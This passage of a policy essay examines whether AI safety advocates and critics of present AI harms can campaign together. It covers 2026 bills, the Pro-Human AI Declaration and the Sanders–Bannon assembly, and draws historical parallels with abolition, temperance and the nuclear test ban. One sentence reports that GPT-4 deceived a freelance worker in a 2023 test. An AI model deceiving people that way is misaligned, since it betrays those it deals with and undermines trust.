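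Their reasons are practical. An official of the building-trades council in central Ohio estimated that data centres provide at least 40% of its members' working hours, and for an electricians' local around Washington the figure is at least 50%. A boilermakers' local in western Pennsylvania took on no apprentices for four years and now has a class of more than 200. Mark McManus, president of the plumbers' and pipefitters' union, argued that if his members refused the work, "the data centers would still be getting built". AI companies similarly argue that if they refused to build superintelligence, others would still build it.

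Teachers, nurses, actors and writers have more to fear from the AI that data centers run. At the AFL-CIO's convention in Minneapolis, unions told politicians in a resolution that they could stand with big technology companies or with working people, but not both. Speakers attacked workplace surveillance, digital replicas and discriminatory algorithms. But Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* reports that several leaders made clear they did not support the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez data center moratorium.

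The bill would require union labour, prevailing wages and apprenticeships on any data centre built after the halt, in an attempt to win over the building trades. Those jobs would come later, if at all, while the halt would end existing ones immediately. A coalition could ask for the labour standards and a local vote without a national halt, but it would lose the leverage that makes the bill useful to safety advocates. Present-harm critics would have to settle this dispute among themselves even if safety advocates had never joined them.

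### The superintelligence ban

In September 2026 Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who leads the progressive members of the House, introduced their bill to ban superintelligence, a measure aimed directly at existential risk. It would also pause work on systems trained with at least 10^25 arithmetic operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules. Companies would then need a federal charter to build or sell such systems, as Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, also lists a "corporate death penalty," which usually means forced dissolution.

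It is difficult to define which systems to ban. The summary covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, which arguably already described the leading models. According to Stan, the text as introduced covers systems that beat human performance in most tasks, or that could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. Casar also wanted to ban systems with warning signs such as the ability to deceive people. Read literally, that might include GPT-4, which tricked a freelance worker in a 2023 test. The threshold for the pause is outdated. Leicht cited it as an example of a demand that technical progress had made unworkable, and more than 30 models had passed it by mid-2025.

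AI company staff who supported the bill included a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind, according to the Associated Press in Fortune, *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach". Some people in the industry objected to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. The bill would direct the government to seek such an agreement, but that week President Trump told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

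The ban's sponsors are progressives, but their summary contains no provisions on lost jobs, biased software or electricity bills. Present-harm critics would get slower companies and a new regulator, but would have to campaign for everything else they want. The moratorium bill includes something for nearly every group, so many people have a reason to object to it. The ban contains fewer demands, but this also gives present-harm groups less reason to support it with money and votes.

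#### Whether a pause protects the leading companies

Some present-harm critics suspect that a pause would benefit the companies it is meant to restrain. When Sam Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency in May 2023, critics accused him of trying to keep out competitors. A pause that let the leading companies keep selling their existing models would bar newcomers from training better ones. Charters could have the same effect after the pause, because a company with hundreds of lawyers can apply more easily than a start-up. A data-centre moratorium would make existing computing power scarcer and more valuable, and the largest companies own much of it.

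A pause would also hurt those companies. They have raised money by promising more powerful models, and competitors just below the limit could catch up while the leaders waited. Whether a pause hurt the leaders more than it helped them would depend on how long it lasted and what they could still do with existing models. A coalition could reduce the danger by making the leaders earn a charter for models already on sale, and by applying rules on prices, privacy and discrimination throughout the pause. Safety advocates would lose nothing by accepting those conditions, and present-harm critics would have less reason to see the pause as favoring the industry.

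### What each side puts first

In July 2025 more than 90 organisations launched the People's AI Action Plan in opposition to the Trump administration's AI policy. They included unions, consumer and environmental groups, and research institutes critical of AI companies. The announcement, published by the AI Now Institute, lists aims such as good jobs, safe online spaces for children and affordable clean energy, and leaves each organisation to develop its own policies. It does not mention extinction or superintelligence.

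*A Narrow Path* (2024), a plan from the British safety group ControlAI, starts from a different danger.

| Subject | People's AI Action Plan | ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* |
|---|---|---|
| Main danger | Companies using unsafe AI on workers, patients, children and communities | Superintelligence that nobody can control |
| Main remedy | A say for the people affected, including the power to refuse some uses altogether | A ban on superintelligence for 20 years and licences for powerful models |
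| Companies' power | Relief from technology monopolies | The same limits for every developer |
| Energy and jobs | Among the central aims | Outside the core measures |
| Other countries | Little attention, since the plan is for the American public | International institutions to prevent a race |

Few demands on either list conflict with those on the other. A group could support both nurses' right to refuse an untested system and a ban on superintelligence. Ranking the demands is difficult, because the first demand on each list is absent from the other.

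None of the main AI safety organisations was among the plan's founding members. Less than a year later, 14 of those members and the three safety groups signed the letter asking Congress for "a floor, not a ceiling". The letter was mainly about work, discrimination and privacy, so the safety groups were supporting their partners' priorities. Some of the plan's members had earlier supported SB 1047, which was a priority for safety advocates.

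## Partners one side will not accept, and the risk of partisanship

Groups can agree on a demand and still refuse to campaign for it together because of who else supports it. On 15 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, a White House strategist in Donald Trump's first term, spoke at the same event in Washington and both called for tougher limits on AI. A progressive might refuse to join them for any of three reasons. Bannon's aims may be wrong, so a law he helped shape would do harm. Sharing a stage with Sanders may make Bannon more respectable, even if the law is good. Bannon's presence may also drive away people the campaign needs more than it needs him.

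Each reason calls for different evidence. Bannon's demands, and what his allies have done with power, are evidence about his aims. A researcher could test whether the event gave him legitimacy by comparing how much people trusted him before and after it, and whether he drives people away by counting who joined because of him and who left. Evidence that Bannon's views are repugnant does not show that the campaign lost supporters, and a partner with admirable aims can still put people off.

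### Safety groups' money and company ties

Many present-harm critics have similar doubts about safety groups. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the September event, started with $10 million from Elon Musk in 2015 and received about $665 million in cryptocurrency from Vitalik Buterin in 2021, according to *The “Pro-Human Assembly” on AI* (2026), a hostile account from the World Socialist Web Site. The article also criticises the institute's 2022 offer of $100,000 to a foundation created by *Nya Dagbladet*, a Swedish publication that spreads conspiracy theories about Jews. The institute says it withdrew the offer after further checks and paid nothing.

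Some safety funders have also been close to AI companies. Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded the institute, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Open Philanthropy, for years the field's largest donor, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017 and received a seat on its board.

Critics fear such ties produce rules the companies like. AI Now Institute's *U.K.'s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited but Meaningful Progress* quotes Amba Kak, the institute's executive director, who saw "a complete industry capture of this conversation" at Britain's 2023 summit. She warned that if companies set the tone, regulation would entrench their interests.

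A group controlled by its donors is unlikely to oppose them. By that test, safety groups have a mixed record. The Center for AI Safety organised the November 2026 statement against Anthropic, and the Future of Life Institute wants to prohibit the race to superintelligence, in which Musk's company competes. Public First, which received $40 million from Anthropic, has more to do to show that it is independent of its donor.

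Present-harm groups take company money too. In 2025 the American Federation of Teachers accepted $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic for a centre that trains teachers to use AI, so a rule against partners with any company funding would exclude one of the largest unions campaigning on AI. Coalition partners could instead ask each other to publish their funding and explain how they would manage without their largest donor.

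### The TESCREAL charge

Other critics object to what they think the safety movement ultimately wants. In "The TESCREAL Bundle", a 2024 paper, Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres argue that seven overlapping philosophies drive the attempt to build AI that can do everything people can. The acronym stands for:

- transhumanism, the use of technology to surpass the limits of the human body and mind
- extropianism, an optimistic version of transhumanism that began in California in the late 1980s
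- singularitarianism, the belief that superintelligence will soon transform the world
- cosmism, which in its modern form hopes that people will merge with machines and spread through space
- rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, which supplied many of the safety movement's recruits

Much of the argument rests on the history of eugenics, whose early twentieth-century supporters wanted to improve humanity by controlling who had children. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, became president of Britain's Eugenics Society two years later. Gebru and Torres argue that the later movements kept the eugenicists' ambition to create superior beings and their habit of ranking people by intelligence. Critics often point to Nick Bostrom, who wrote in a 1996 email that Black people were less intelligent than white people and apologised for it in 2023. On this view,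 people who warn about superintelligence and people who rush to build it want the same future and disagree about how to get there.

Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument that does not depend on this history. Testers need to know what a system is for, so nobody can properly test a system meant to do any task. They want developers to build systems for defined tasks instead.

The history does not show that warnings about superintelligence are false. Madison Grant, a leading American eugenicist, helped save California's redwoods, and the trees were worth saving whatever he believed. Defenders also object that the acronym treats rivals as one movement, as Ozy Brennan argued in the magazine *Asterisk*. Eliezer Yudkowsky wants to halt work that others the acronym covers want to speed up, and a campaign for a halt can use his help regardless of his hopes for the distant future. Those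 hopes would matter more if the campaign succeeded, because a safety advocate who eventually wants superintelligence would support ending the halt once the technology seemed safe, and Gebru probably would not.

The charge also fits the movement's founders better than many of its newer supporters. The Future of Life Institute's preamble to the Pro-Human AI Declaration condemns an "influential fringe" that wants to alter or replace humanity. In November 2026, Torres signed the same statement on Anthropic as Nate Soares, the president of the institute Yudkowsky founded. Torres's objection evidently did not rule out one joint statement, but it would make a merger hard to imagine.

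### Doubts about anti-technology and left-wing partners

Many safety advocates like technology, and some joined the movement because they want AI to cure diseases without escaping human control. They worry that a partner who wants AI out of schools, hospitals and offices would restrict useful products while leaving research on the most powerful systems alone. The declaration would deny AI legal personhood and forbid companies to design systems that deserve it. Accepting those terms would be another concession for some effective altruists, who think future AI systems may have interests that matter morally.

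Safety advocates also doubt how long some conservative partners would stay. Nguyen (2026), in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance*, reports that opinion on particular models divides along party lines, with Musk's Grok seen as the "based" AI and Anthropic's as the "woke" one. A conservative who mainly objects to a chatbot's politics might be satisfied with a different chatbot.

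The usual complaint about left-wing partners is that they do not believe AI is powerful. Catherine Bracy runs TechEquity, which leads a coalition of more than 40 left-leaning groups in California. In *The Critics are Right*, she concedes that many of her colleagues think the chatbots have fooled everyone else. A partner who believes this has little reason to spend money on limiting superintelligence. Bracy argues that the left needs a political programme for AI whether or not machines are about to match people, because the technology is already changing society. But she complains that safety groups have more money than the left and "seem to save their harshest critiques for us".

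### The declaration written in New Orleans

The Future of Life Institute tried to overcome these objections by bringing people together in person. Its co-founder, Max Tegmark, invited about 90 people to a hotel in New Orleans, and according to Nguyen none of them knew who else was coming. The institute's *Keep The Future Human* (2026) dates the meeting to 26–28 January and lists the attendees. They included staff from the American Civil Liberties Union and the conservative Heritage Foundation, safety advocates such as Soares and Holly Elmore, and Megan Garcia, whose son died by suicide after using a chatbot.

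Nguyen reports that 94% of those present approved even the least popular principle. The published text has 33 principles, but AFP counted 34 in *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026), perhaps because the institute's draft lists one twice.

| Theme | Principles | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping humans in charge | 7 | No superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it; an off switch for powerful systems |
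| Avoiding concentration of power | 6 | No AI monopolies; no government bailouts of AI companies |
| Protecting the human experience | 7 | Tests of whether chatbots increase suicidal thoughts; labels on AI-generated content |
| Human agency and liberty | 6 | A right to delete personal data; no legal personhood for AI |
| Responsibility and accountability | 7 | Liability for developers; criminal penalties for some executives |

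The principles do not name extinction, though several address it. They omit copyright, data centres and discrimination, even though research on AI ethics largely began with discrimination. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a labour body, added a statement that filled some of these gaps. It asked for stronger collective bargaining, copyright protection and civil rights for workers, and rejected the idea that people must accept AI as inevitable.

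By December 2026, 908 people and 313 organisations had signed the *Pro-Human AI Declaration*, according to the Future of Life Institute. They had agreed only to "the spirit" of the principles, in the declaration's words. Signatories on the right included Bannon, the broadcaster Glenn Beck and the Institute for Family Studies. Those on the left included Ralph Nader, Public Citizen and Progressive Democrats of America.

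The institute kept companies out of the drafting. Emilia Javorsky, who directs its programme on the future, told Nguyen that corporate interests had come to dominate other meetings she had attended. The principles the institute organised in 2017 had the support of Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis. Although the industry had no part in drafting the new text, Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, signed it.

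#### Who was missing

Hardin's announcement in March named none of the best-known organisations that research present harms, such as the AI Now Institute, Data & Society and Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute. Nobody from those three is on the list of people in New Orleans either. All three took part in the People's AI Action Plan of 2025, so they were willing to join a broad coalition.

They may have refused an invitation, or the institute may not have sent one, and neither Hardin nor Nguyen reports which. A refusal would be evidence that the institute or its guests drove them away, while the lack of an invitation would show only whom the organisers wanted.

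The two coalitions partly overlap. The AI Now Institute lists the Electronic Privacy Information Center, the campaign group Ekō, Demand Progress and the Economic Security Project as supporters of the plan, and people from all four organisations or their affiliates attended the New Orleans meeting. Colin McGlynn of Demand Progress wrote in his biography for the meeting that the tension between AI ethics and AI safety was counterproductive for both.

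### The assembly and a new coalition

The alliance appeared in public at the Pro-Human Assembly on 15 September. Several hundred people attended, according to *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026). The speakers included Sanders, Bannon, Senator Marsha Blackburn, Representative Greg Casar, the former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon, union leaders, Hollywood actors and clergy.

The organisers also used the day to launch the Pro-Human AI Coalition, which planned to work on the state legislative sessions starting in January. Its founders include Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute and Frank McCourt, a billionaire who founded Project Liberty, a group that wants people to control their own data. The coalition lists five organisations on its steering committee: the Future of Life Institute, Project Liberty, the Omidyar Network, Ergo Impact and Mila, a Canadian AI research institute. No union,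 church or parents' group has a seat, though such groups accounted for much of the assembly's breadth.

One of the coalition's programmes aims to design AI systems that are "safe, open, and fair". That may suit a technology charity, but someone who joined to stop a data centre might not want to help build a better kind of AI.

### Sharing a stage with Steve Bannon

The World Socialist Web Site accused Sanders and the union leaders of legitimising "the fascist right". It objected to Bannon and Amy Kremer, who helped organise the rally before the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. As evidence, it noted that Sanders and Bannon spoke one after the other and that Tegmark introduced them in nearly identical language.

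This shows that the organisers treated the two men as equals, but not that anyone came to think better of Bannon. The site is also hostile to Sanders and to union leaders in general, so its criticism does not mean that the campaign lost many likely recruits. *Battle over AI Creates New Political Allies and Enemies* (2026), in another socialist magazine, International Viewpoint, listed Bannon beside Sanders and Elizabeth Warren among those who want to restrain AI, without objecting to him.

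The independent outlet Spitfire News asked who would enforce the laws such a coalition wins. It reported on a Manhattan meeting of Humans First, an advocacy group that started inside the Center for AI Safety and now employs both left-wing organisers and Trump supporters. Nearly everyone there raised a hand when asked whether mass surveillance worried them. But the group supports a Florida bill that would bar children from having accounts with companion chatbots unless a parent agrees. Enforcing it would probably require companies to check every user's age, often with government identity documents.

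The outlet added that federal laws would be in the hands of the Trump administration, and that state laws could depend on governors such as Ron DeSantis. It also reported that Blackburn had suggested a child-safety bill would keep children from information about being transgender. These objections concern Blackburn's aims and the laws themselves, so organisers could not answer them by taking Bannon off the stage.

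The organisers made a general case for working with opponents and did not defend Bannon in particular. In their programme for the day, they promised "a space grounded in trust", according to NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026). Javorsky said people in New Orleans kept telling her that if they got AI wrong, they would lose the chance to argue about anything else. Randi Weingarten, the president of the American Federation of Teachers, thought lawmakers would find a union harder to ignore if it came with churches and conservatives.

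Javorsky's argument is persuasive to someone who thinks AI is the most urgent danger, but an immigrant who fears deportation may consider Bannon's politics at least as urgent. Semafor's *AI loses a Dallas debate* reports that Joe Allen of Humans First, a former correspondent for Bannon's show, told a right-wing audience that data centres are incubators for "algorithmic immigrants" that have "invaded other companies". A speech like that may win support for AI regulation by appealing to hostility towards immigrants, whom other members of the coalition are trying to protect.

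A politically mixed coalition can also attract people. Bracy estimated that she had never met 97% of the people at the New Orleans gathering, and she came home arguing that the left should champion the declaration. To know whether Bannon's involvement lost the campaign more support than it gained, the organisers would need to count supporters like her as well as those who stayed away.

### Whether AI safety is becoming a partisan cause

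The one clear use of Bannon's presence was to show Republicans that restraining AI was not only a left-wing idea. Some safety advocates fear that an alliance with the left would turn Republicans against them, as happened with climate policy.

Voters had not divided sharply by party over AI by early 2026. In a Future of Life Institute survey of 1,004 likely voters that February, 89% of Kamala Harris voters and 73% of Trump voters preferred human control to fast, lightly regulated AI. The institute has an interest in the answer, and the wording made human control easy to choose. But a 2025 Pew Research Center survey also found little difference between the parties, with 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats more concerned than excited about AI. Republicans had been more worried than Democrats in Pew's earlier surveys. All these surveys predate the ban on superintelligence that Sanders and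 Casar introduced in September 2026, so they don't show how opinion changed afterward.

Party leaders were further apart. Two days before the assembly, Trump told reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins", and the House speaker, Mike Johnson, rejected a moratorium because he thought China would overtake the United States. Warren supported a pause the day after the assembly. Sanders did little to win Republicans over in his own speech. He asked Trump for a treaty with China but called Trump's ignorance about AI "truly embarrassing" (Curi, 2026, *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*).

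But Trump had favoured light regulation long before that speech. AI safety could become a Democratic cause even if safety groups avoided Sanders, because a Republican president opposed it. Researchers could separate the two explanations by describing the same proposal to three groups of Republicans, naming Sanders as its sponsor to one group, Bannon to another and nobody to the third. If support were lower only in the group that heard Sanders's name, that would show that his sponsorship loses Republican support.

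#### Safety money in Democratic primaries

Safety groups have not always backed the left's candidates. In March 2026 a committee in the Public First network spent more than $1 million to help Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina keep her seat. She narrowly won the Democratic primary against Nida Allam, whom Sanders had endorsed. The spending helped show that safety groups were independent of the Sanders movement, but it also gave his supporters a reason to distrust the people who later wanted his help with a ban.

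A different difficulty arose in the June primary in Manhattan, where Humans First was on the same side as Public First, a group that Anthropic had helped to fund. Public First supported Alex Bores, and Humans First held its meeting in the district because AI companies were spending so heavily against him. At that meeting, organisers promoted a pledge for politicians to refuse money from 11 companies, including Anthropic.

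Neither primary measured opinion on AI alone. *How a New York Primary Wound Up at the Center* (Nichols, 2026) describes several contests within the Manhattan race. Supporters of Micah Lasher could see it as a vote for the retiring congressman's careful committee work, while other candidates offered public-health expertise, opposition to Trump or the Kennedy name. Foushee and Allam also differed on much besides AI. Still, the races show that safety donors and progressives can want similar laws but support different people to write them.

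### After the first demand

An alliance across parties is most likely to agree on a narrow first demand. In May 2026 more than 60 Trump allies, including Bannon and Kremer, asked the president to have the most powerful models tested and approved before release, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Sanders's data-centre bill also calls for a government review before release. The two sides might later disagree about what reviewers should check for, since progressives would want them to look for racial discrimination and many conservatives for bias against their own views.

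China would divide Sanders and Bannon sooner. At the assembly, Sanders called for a treaty with Xi Jinping to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Bannon wanted to "quarantine" the whole technology from the Chinese Communist Party before dealing with regulation at home. They could agree for a while on chips, because Sanders's data-centre bill would ban exports to any country without comparable laws, which now includes China. But if China accepted such laws, Sanders would have the agreement he wanted and a reason to lift the ban, while Bannon would want to keep it. This disagreement is serious for safety advocates because a halt in one country leaves the others free to continue.

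They also want to use different powers. Stan reports that Bannon said Congress would be too slow and the slowdown had to come from executive action. An executive order could take effect quickly, but it would give the decision to a president whom Sanders's supporters distrust, and the next president could cancel it.

Garcia told Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, that parents like her would not accept a bad AI law in exchange for a good version of the Kids Online Safety Act. Some digital-rights groups oppose that act because they fear censorship, so the coalition would struggle to take a position on it.

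Conservatives and progressives can also press for the same measure without campaigning together. In the May letter, Trump's allies made the case to him in their own terms, without Democrats. It had not persuaded him by September, but a Republican senator who wanted to support testing could cite it without defending Sanders.

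## What earlier campaigns gained and lost by joining causes

Like AI campaigners, opponents of slavery, alcohol, nuclear weapons and climate change had to decide whether to campaign with others, which partners to accept and how many demands to make. The table lists the causes they joined, the terms on which they joined them and the results.

| Campaign | Causes | Terms | Won | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
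| British abolition, from 1787 | The slave trade first, slavery later | Quakers and Anglicans on one committee with one demand | Bans on the trade (1807) and on slavery (1833) | Decades of freedom for people already enslaved |
| American Anti-Slavery Society, 1840 | Slavery and women's rights | An equal role for women in the society | Experience that women used in their own movement | Unity and a major donor |
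| Woman's Christian Temperance Union | Alcohol, votes for women, labour laws and more | One organisation with a wide programme | A mass membership and support for women's suffrage | Focus on alcohol |
| Anti-Saloon League | Alcohol alone | Support for any candidate who voted against alcohol | National Prohibition (1919) | Prohibition itself (1933) |
| Test-ban campaign, to 1963 | Fallout and the arms race | Separate groups with one demand | A ban on tests above ground | Public pressure against the arms race |
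| Nuclear Freeze, 1980s | Nuclear weapons alone | Hundreds of endorsers and one demand | Softer US policy and, some historians argue, later treaties | Clear wording in Congress |
| Cap and trade, 2009–10 | Climate and business interests | A plan negotiated in private | A vote in the House | The bill |
| Inflation Reduction Act, 2022 | Climate, jobs, industry and health costs | One budget law | About $370 billion for energy and climate | Limits on emissions and, in 2025, many of the subsidies |

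Wars, elections and changes of leader also affected these results, so historians disagree about how much credit or blame the campaigners deserve.

### Attacking the slave trade before slavery

British Quakers first organised against the slave trade on their own. In 1783 they formed a committee, printed 12,000 copies of a pamphlet and sent it to every member of Parliament with a petition signed by 300 Quakers. Quakers in the World's *Anti-Slavery in Britain* says this effort had no real impact because Quakers were too far outside the established church to have influence. In 1787 they formed a new committee with three Anglicans, including Granville Sharp and Thomas Clarkson. William Wilberforce, another Anglican, spoke for it in Parliament, where Quakers could not sit.

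The committee widened its membership but kept its demand narrow. According to Harmer, Sharp wanted it to campaign against slavery as well as the slave trade, and the other founders refused. Discovering Bristol's *The national campaign* explains that the founders expected more success from tackling the two separately, and feared that aiming too high might gain them nothing. Clarkson later added that Parliament clearly had the power to regulate trade, while freeing people whom planters legally owned would have provoked a fight over property. He said the committee also hoped that planters who could no longer buy new captives would have to treat the people they held better, and that slavery would gradually disappear.

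The single demand was popular. In a little over fifteen months the committee distributed almost 80,000 pamphlets, reports and letters, and in 1792 Parliament received 519 petitions against the slave trade. The House of Commons voted that year to end the trade gradually, but the House of Lords delayed, and war with revolutionary France made public campaigning look dangerous. The abolitionists recovered in 1806, when they supported a law that stopped British traders from supplying enslaved people to foreign colonies. Its sponsors presented it as a way to weaken the enemy. The law ended well over half of the British trade, and Parliament banned the rest in 1807.

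Slavery did not then disappear as hoped. Abolitionists had to start a second campaign in 1823, and Parliament did not pass a law against slavery until 1833. Even then, Parliament forced most of the freed people to keep working for their former owners until 1838, and paid the owners £20 million in compensation. The people the founders had left out of their 1787 demand waited half a century for freedom, and many died enslaved.

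Whether a wider demand would have freed enslaved people sooner depends partly on why Parliament acted. The historian Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that Britain gave up slavery as the Caribbean colonies lost their economic value. Seymour Drescher answered in *Econocide* (1977) that the colonies were still profitable in 1807, and gave much more credit to public pressure. Other historians emphasise revolts by enslaved people, especially the Jamaican uprising of 1831–32. The committee's choice of a demand that could attract mass support mattered a great deal if Drescher is right, but much less if Williams is.

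### The American split of 1840

From its founding in 1833, the American Anti-Slavery Society demanded an end to slavery. It grew from 60 members to 250,000 by 1840, according to Teaching American History. Women did much of the work, and Macmillan's *Abolitionism and Women's Rights* calls their societies the backbone of the petition campaigns. The newspaper editor William Lloyd Garrison and his supporters wanted women to help run the society too. Their opponents argued that "the woman question" frightened off people who would otherwise oppose slavery, according to *Historical Background on Antislavery*.

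The two sides clashed at the society's convention in May 1840, when the majority put Abby Kelley, a Quaker lecturer, on the business committee. Several hundred delegates walked out. Essential Civil War Curriculum's *The Abolitionist Movement* puts the number at about 300, while Smith, in *The Liberty Party*, counts more than 450. Those who left, including Lewis Tappan, one of the society's chief financiers, founded a rival society that excluded women from membership.

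Tappan said that far more than women's rights was at stake, and Smith agrees. The delegates also disagreed about whether to run their own candidates for office, and about Garrison's attacks on the churches and the Constitution. The dispute over women's rights was therefore not the only cause of the split. The society might still have divided over elections if it had avoided the subject of women's rights.

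Historians' view of Garrison has changed. In the 1930s, Gilbert Barnes saw him as a liability whose other causes drove supporters away. Aileen Kraditor defended him in *Means and Ends in American Abolitionism* (1969). She argued that Garrison wanted a society open to anyone who opposed slavery, whatever else they believed, and that it was his opponents who tried to impose a test on members. Tappan, for example, could have let a woman serve on a committee without having to campaign for women's rights.

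The split was less damaging than it looked. University of Texas at Austin's *Divisions within the Anti-Slavery Movement* points out that no single organisation could speak for abolitionism afterwards, but the movement continued to grow. The Liberty Party, which some of Garrison's opponents supported, won about 7,000 votes in the 1840 presidential election and about 62,000 in 1844. Women took the fundraising and organising skills they had learned into the women's rights movement, and *American Anti-Slavery Society* argues that sexism among abolitionists helped push them there.

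### "Do Everything" and the single-issue League

American opponents of alcohol tried both a narrow programme and a wide one. Annie Wittenmyer, the first president of the Woman's Christian Temperance Union, did not want to link alcohol to other issues, according to Independent Women's *Celebrating 100 Years of the Women's Vote* (2020). In 1879 the members replaced her with Frances Willard, who wanted to link them. *Truth-Telling* lists prison reform, child welfare, labour laws and votes for women among the causes Willard added. She called this the "Do Everything" policy.

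In her 1893 speech *The Do Everything Policy*, Willard defended the policy on practical grounds. She argued that the liquor trade had allies, including gambling houses, sections of the press and politicians who depended on it, and that the Union had to fight them too. Her critics compared the Union to a river that would be ruined if its water ran off into many channels. Willard answered that the Nile was the most useful river of all because Egyptians spread its water over as many fields as they could.

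Her answer changed the test of success to include the Union's work for other causes, but some members had joined to close saloons and still cared most about that. A Macmillan history textbook quotes Willard's later admission that the work had done more for "the liberation of women" than for closing saloons. By the 1890s the saloons were still open, but the Union had 200,000 dues-paying members and many women had learned to speak in public, draft laws and lobby, which was a triumph for supporters of women's rights.

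The Anti-Saloon League, which began in Ohio in 1893, had a single demand. It supported any candidate from either party who would vote against alcohol, and worked to defeat those who would not. Peter Odegard, a political scientist who studied the League during Prohibition, called this method "pressure politics". His *Pressure Politics* describes the League, the organisation most active in the final push for national Prohibition, which the states ratified in January 1919.

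The contrast between the Union and the League is not clear-cut. By the early 1900s the Union had persuaded every state to require lessons on the dangers of alcohol in school, so the League sought votes from people the Union had helped educate. The League also supported a federal income tax, because the government could not easily ban alcohol while it relied on liquor taxes for much of its revenue. The First World War also turned many Americans against brewers, who often had German names.

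Having a single demand did not keep the League from associating with racists either. It judged people by their position on alcohol, so it had little reason to reject the Ku Klux Klan, which also wanted Prohibition enforced. AmericanStudier (2024) cites the historian Howard Ball's finding that the two were closely connected in Birmingham, Alabama, where a local journalist found it hard to tell them apart. Willard's broad programme had a similar flaw. She wanted white southern women in the Union, and the anti-lynching campaigner Ida B. Wells publicly accused her of excusing southern racism to recruit them.

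Prohibition lasted less than fourteen years. The League had more success persuading legislators than drinkers, and voters who had never accepted the law helped repeal it in 1933.

#### Votes for women and the brewers

Willard presented the vote as "home protection". A woman whose husband spent his wages on drink had few legal defences, and with a vote she could help close the saloons. This argument made suffrage respectable to religious women who would never have joined a campaign for equal rights, and it gave the suffragists a partner with branches across the country.

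The alliance with the temperance movement also gave suffragists an enemy in the liquor trade. Brewers and liquor dealers expected women to vote against alcohol, so they paid for campaigns against women's suffrage. In 1896, before California's men voted on suffrage, the suffrage leader Susan B. Anthony asked Frances Willard to hold the Woman's Christian Temperance Union's national convention in another state to avoid alarming the liquor trade. Willard agreed, but the state's liquor dealers still told saloonkeepers, grocers and druggists to vote against the measure, and it lost.

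In 1899, a year after Willard's death, Carrie Chapman Catt of the main suffrage association wrote to the Union. According to the Frances Willard House museum's *Continuing Willard's Work*, she thanked its members for their hard work and asked them to step back from the association, which feared losing men's support. But many women belonged to both campaigns and kept working for both. The museum says the Union continued its suffrage work, while Hewitt and Lawson write that its leaders withdrew from broad social reform and concentrated on alcohol.

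Catt later blamed the liquor trade for many of the suffragists' defeats. Historians have been more cautious, because party bosses and southern defenders of white rule had their own reasons to keep women from voting. Still, the episode shows that a campaign can find it harder to lose a partner's enemies than to distance itself from the partner. Brewers opposed suffrage because of how they expected women to vote, and Anthony could not change that expectation by moving a convention.

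### Fallout and the bomb

The campaign against nuclear testing is the closest historical parallel to the AI debate, because it joined a harm that people were already suffering to a danger that could end civilisation. In 1954, in the Pacific, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb about 1,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Radioactive ash fell on a Japanese tuna boat and sickened its crew, one of whom died. Tests also spread strontium-90, a radioactive substance that the body treats like calcium. It fell on pasture, passed into cows' milk and collected in children's bones.

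The American government denied that nuclear tests were harming anyone. Higuchi's *Political Fallout* describes how scientists and residents in the United States and Britain began checking food and drink for themselves. They found unusually contaminated wheat and milk, which forced officials to admit that the evidence for their assurances was weak. In St. Louis, volunteers collected baby teeth and found rising levels of strontium. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Science and Advocacy Ended Dangerous Nuclear Testing in the United States* notes that the city is more than a thousand miles from the Nevada test site.

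Pacifists, scientists and worried parents could all demand an end to nuclear testing without forming a joint organisation or agreeing on whether fallout or the arms race was the greater danger. Some wanted milk free of fallout, and others hoped a ban would stop the superpowers from developing new weapons. In November 1961 thousands of American women marched with slogans about both, including "End the arms race, not the human race".

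On 5 August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground. The treaty gave parents worried about fallout most of what they wanted, but gave much less to people who feared nuclear war.

#### Why the treaty left out underground tests

One explanation is that governments responded to the narrower complaint, about fallout, to avoid the wider one, about the weapons themselves. Higuchi shows that American opponents of arms control developed underground testing to contain fallout without stopping all tests. A government could then address the public's health concerns and continue to improve its weapons.

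But the negotiators had spent years trying to ban every test. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, explain that underground explosions were hard to tell from earthquakes, so the Americans wanted inspectors on Soviet soil. By late 1962 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was hinting that he might accept two or three inspections a year. American officials thought eight to ten would be enough to deter cheating, and President Kennedy would have considered five or six. Leaving out underground tests removed the need for inspections.

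The governments also had reasons besides fallout for wanting a treaty. Kennedy hoped to stop more countries from getting the bomb, above all China, while the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to go on testing and accepted the treaty only on conditions. The campaign's focus on milk may well have helped to produce the partial ban, and it probably did not prevent a complete one, since the governments had spent five years failing to agree on one.

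#### After the treaty

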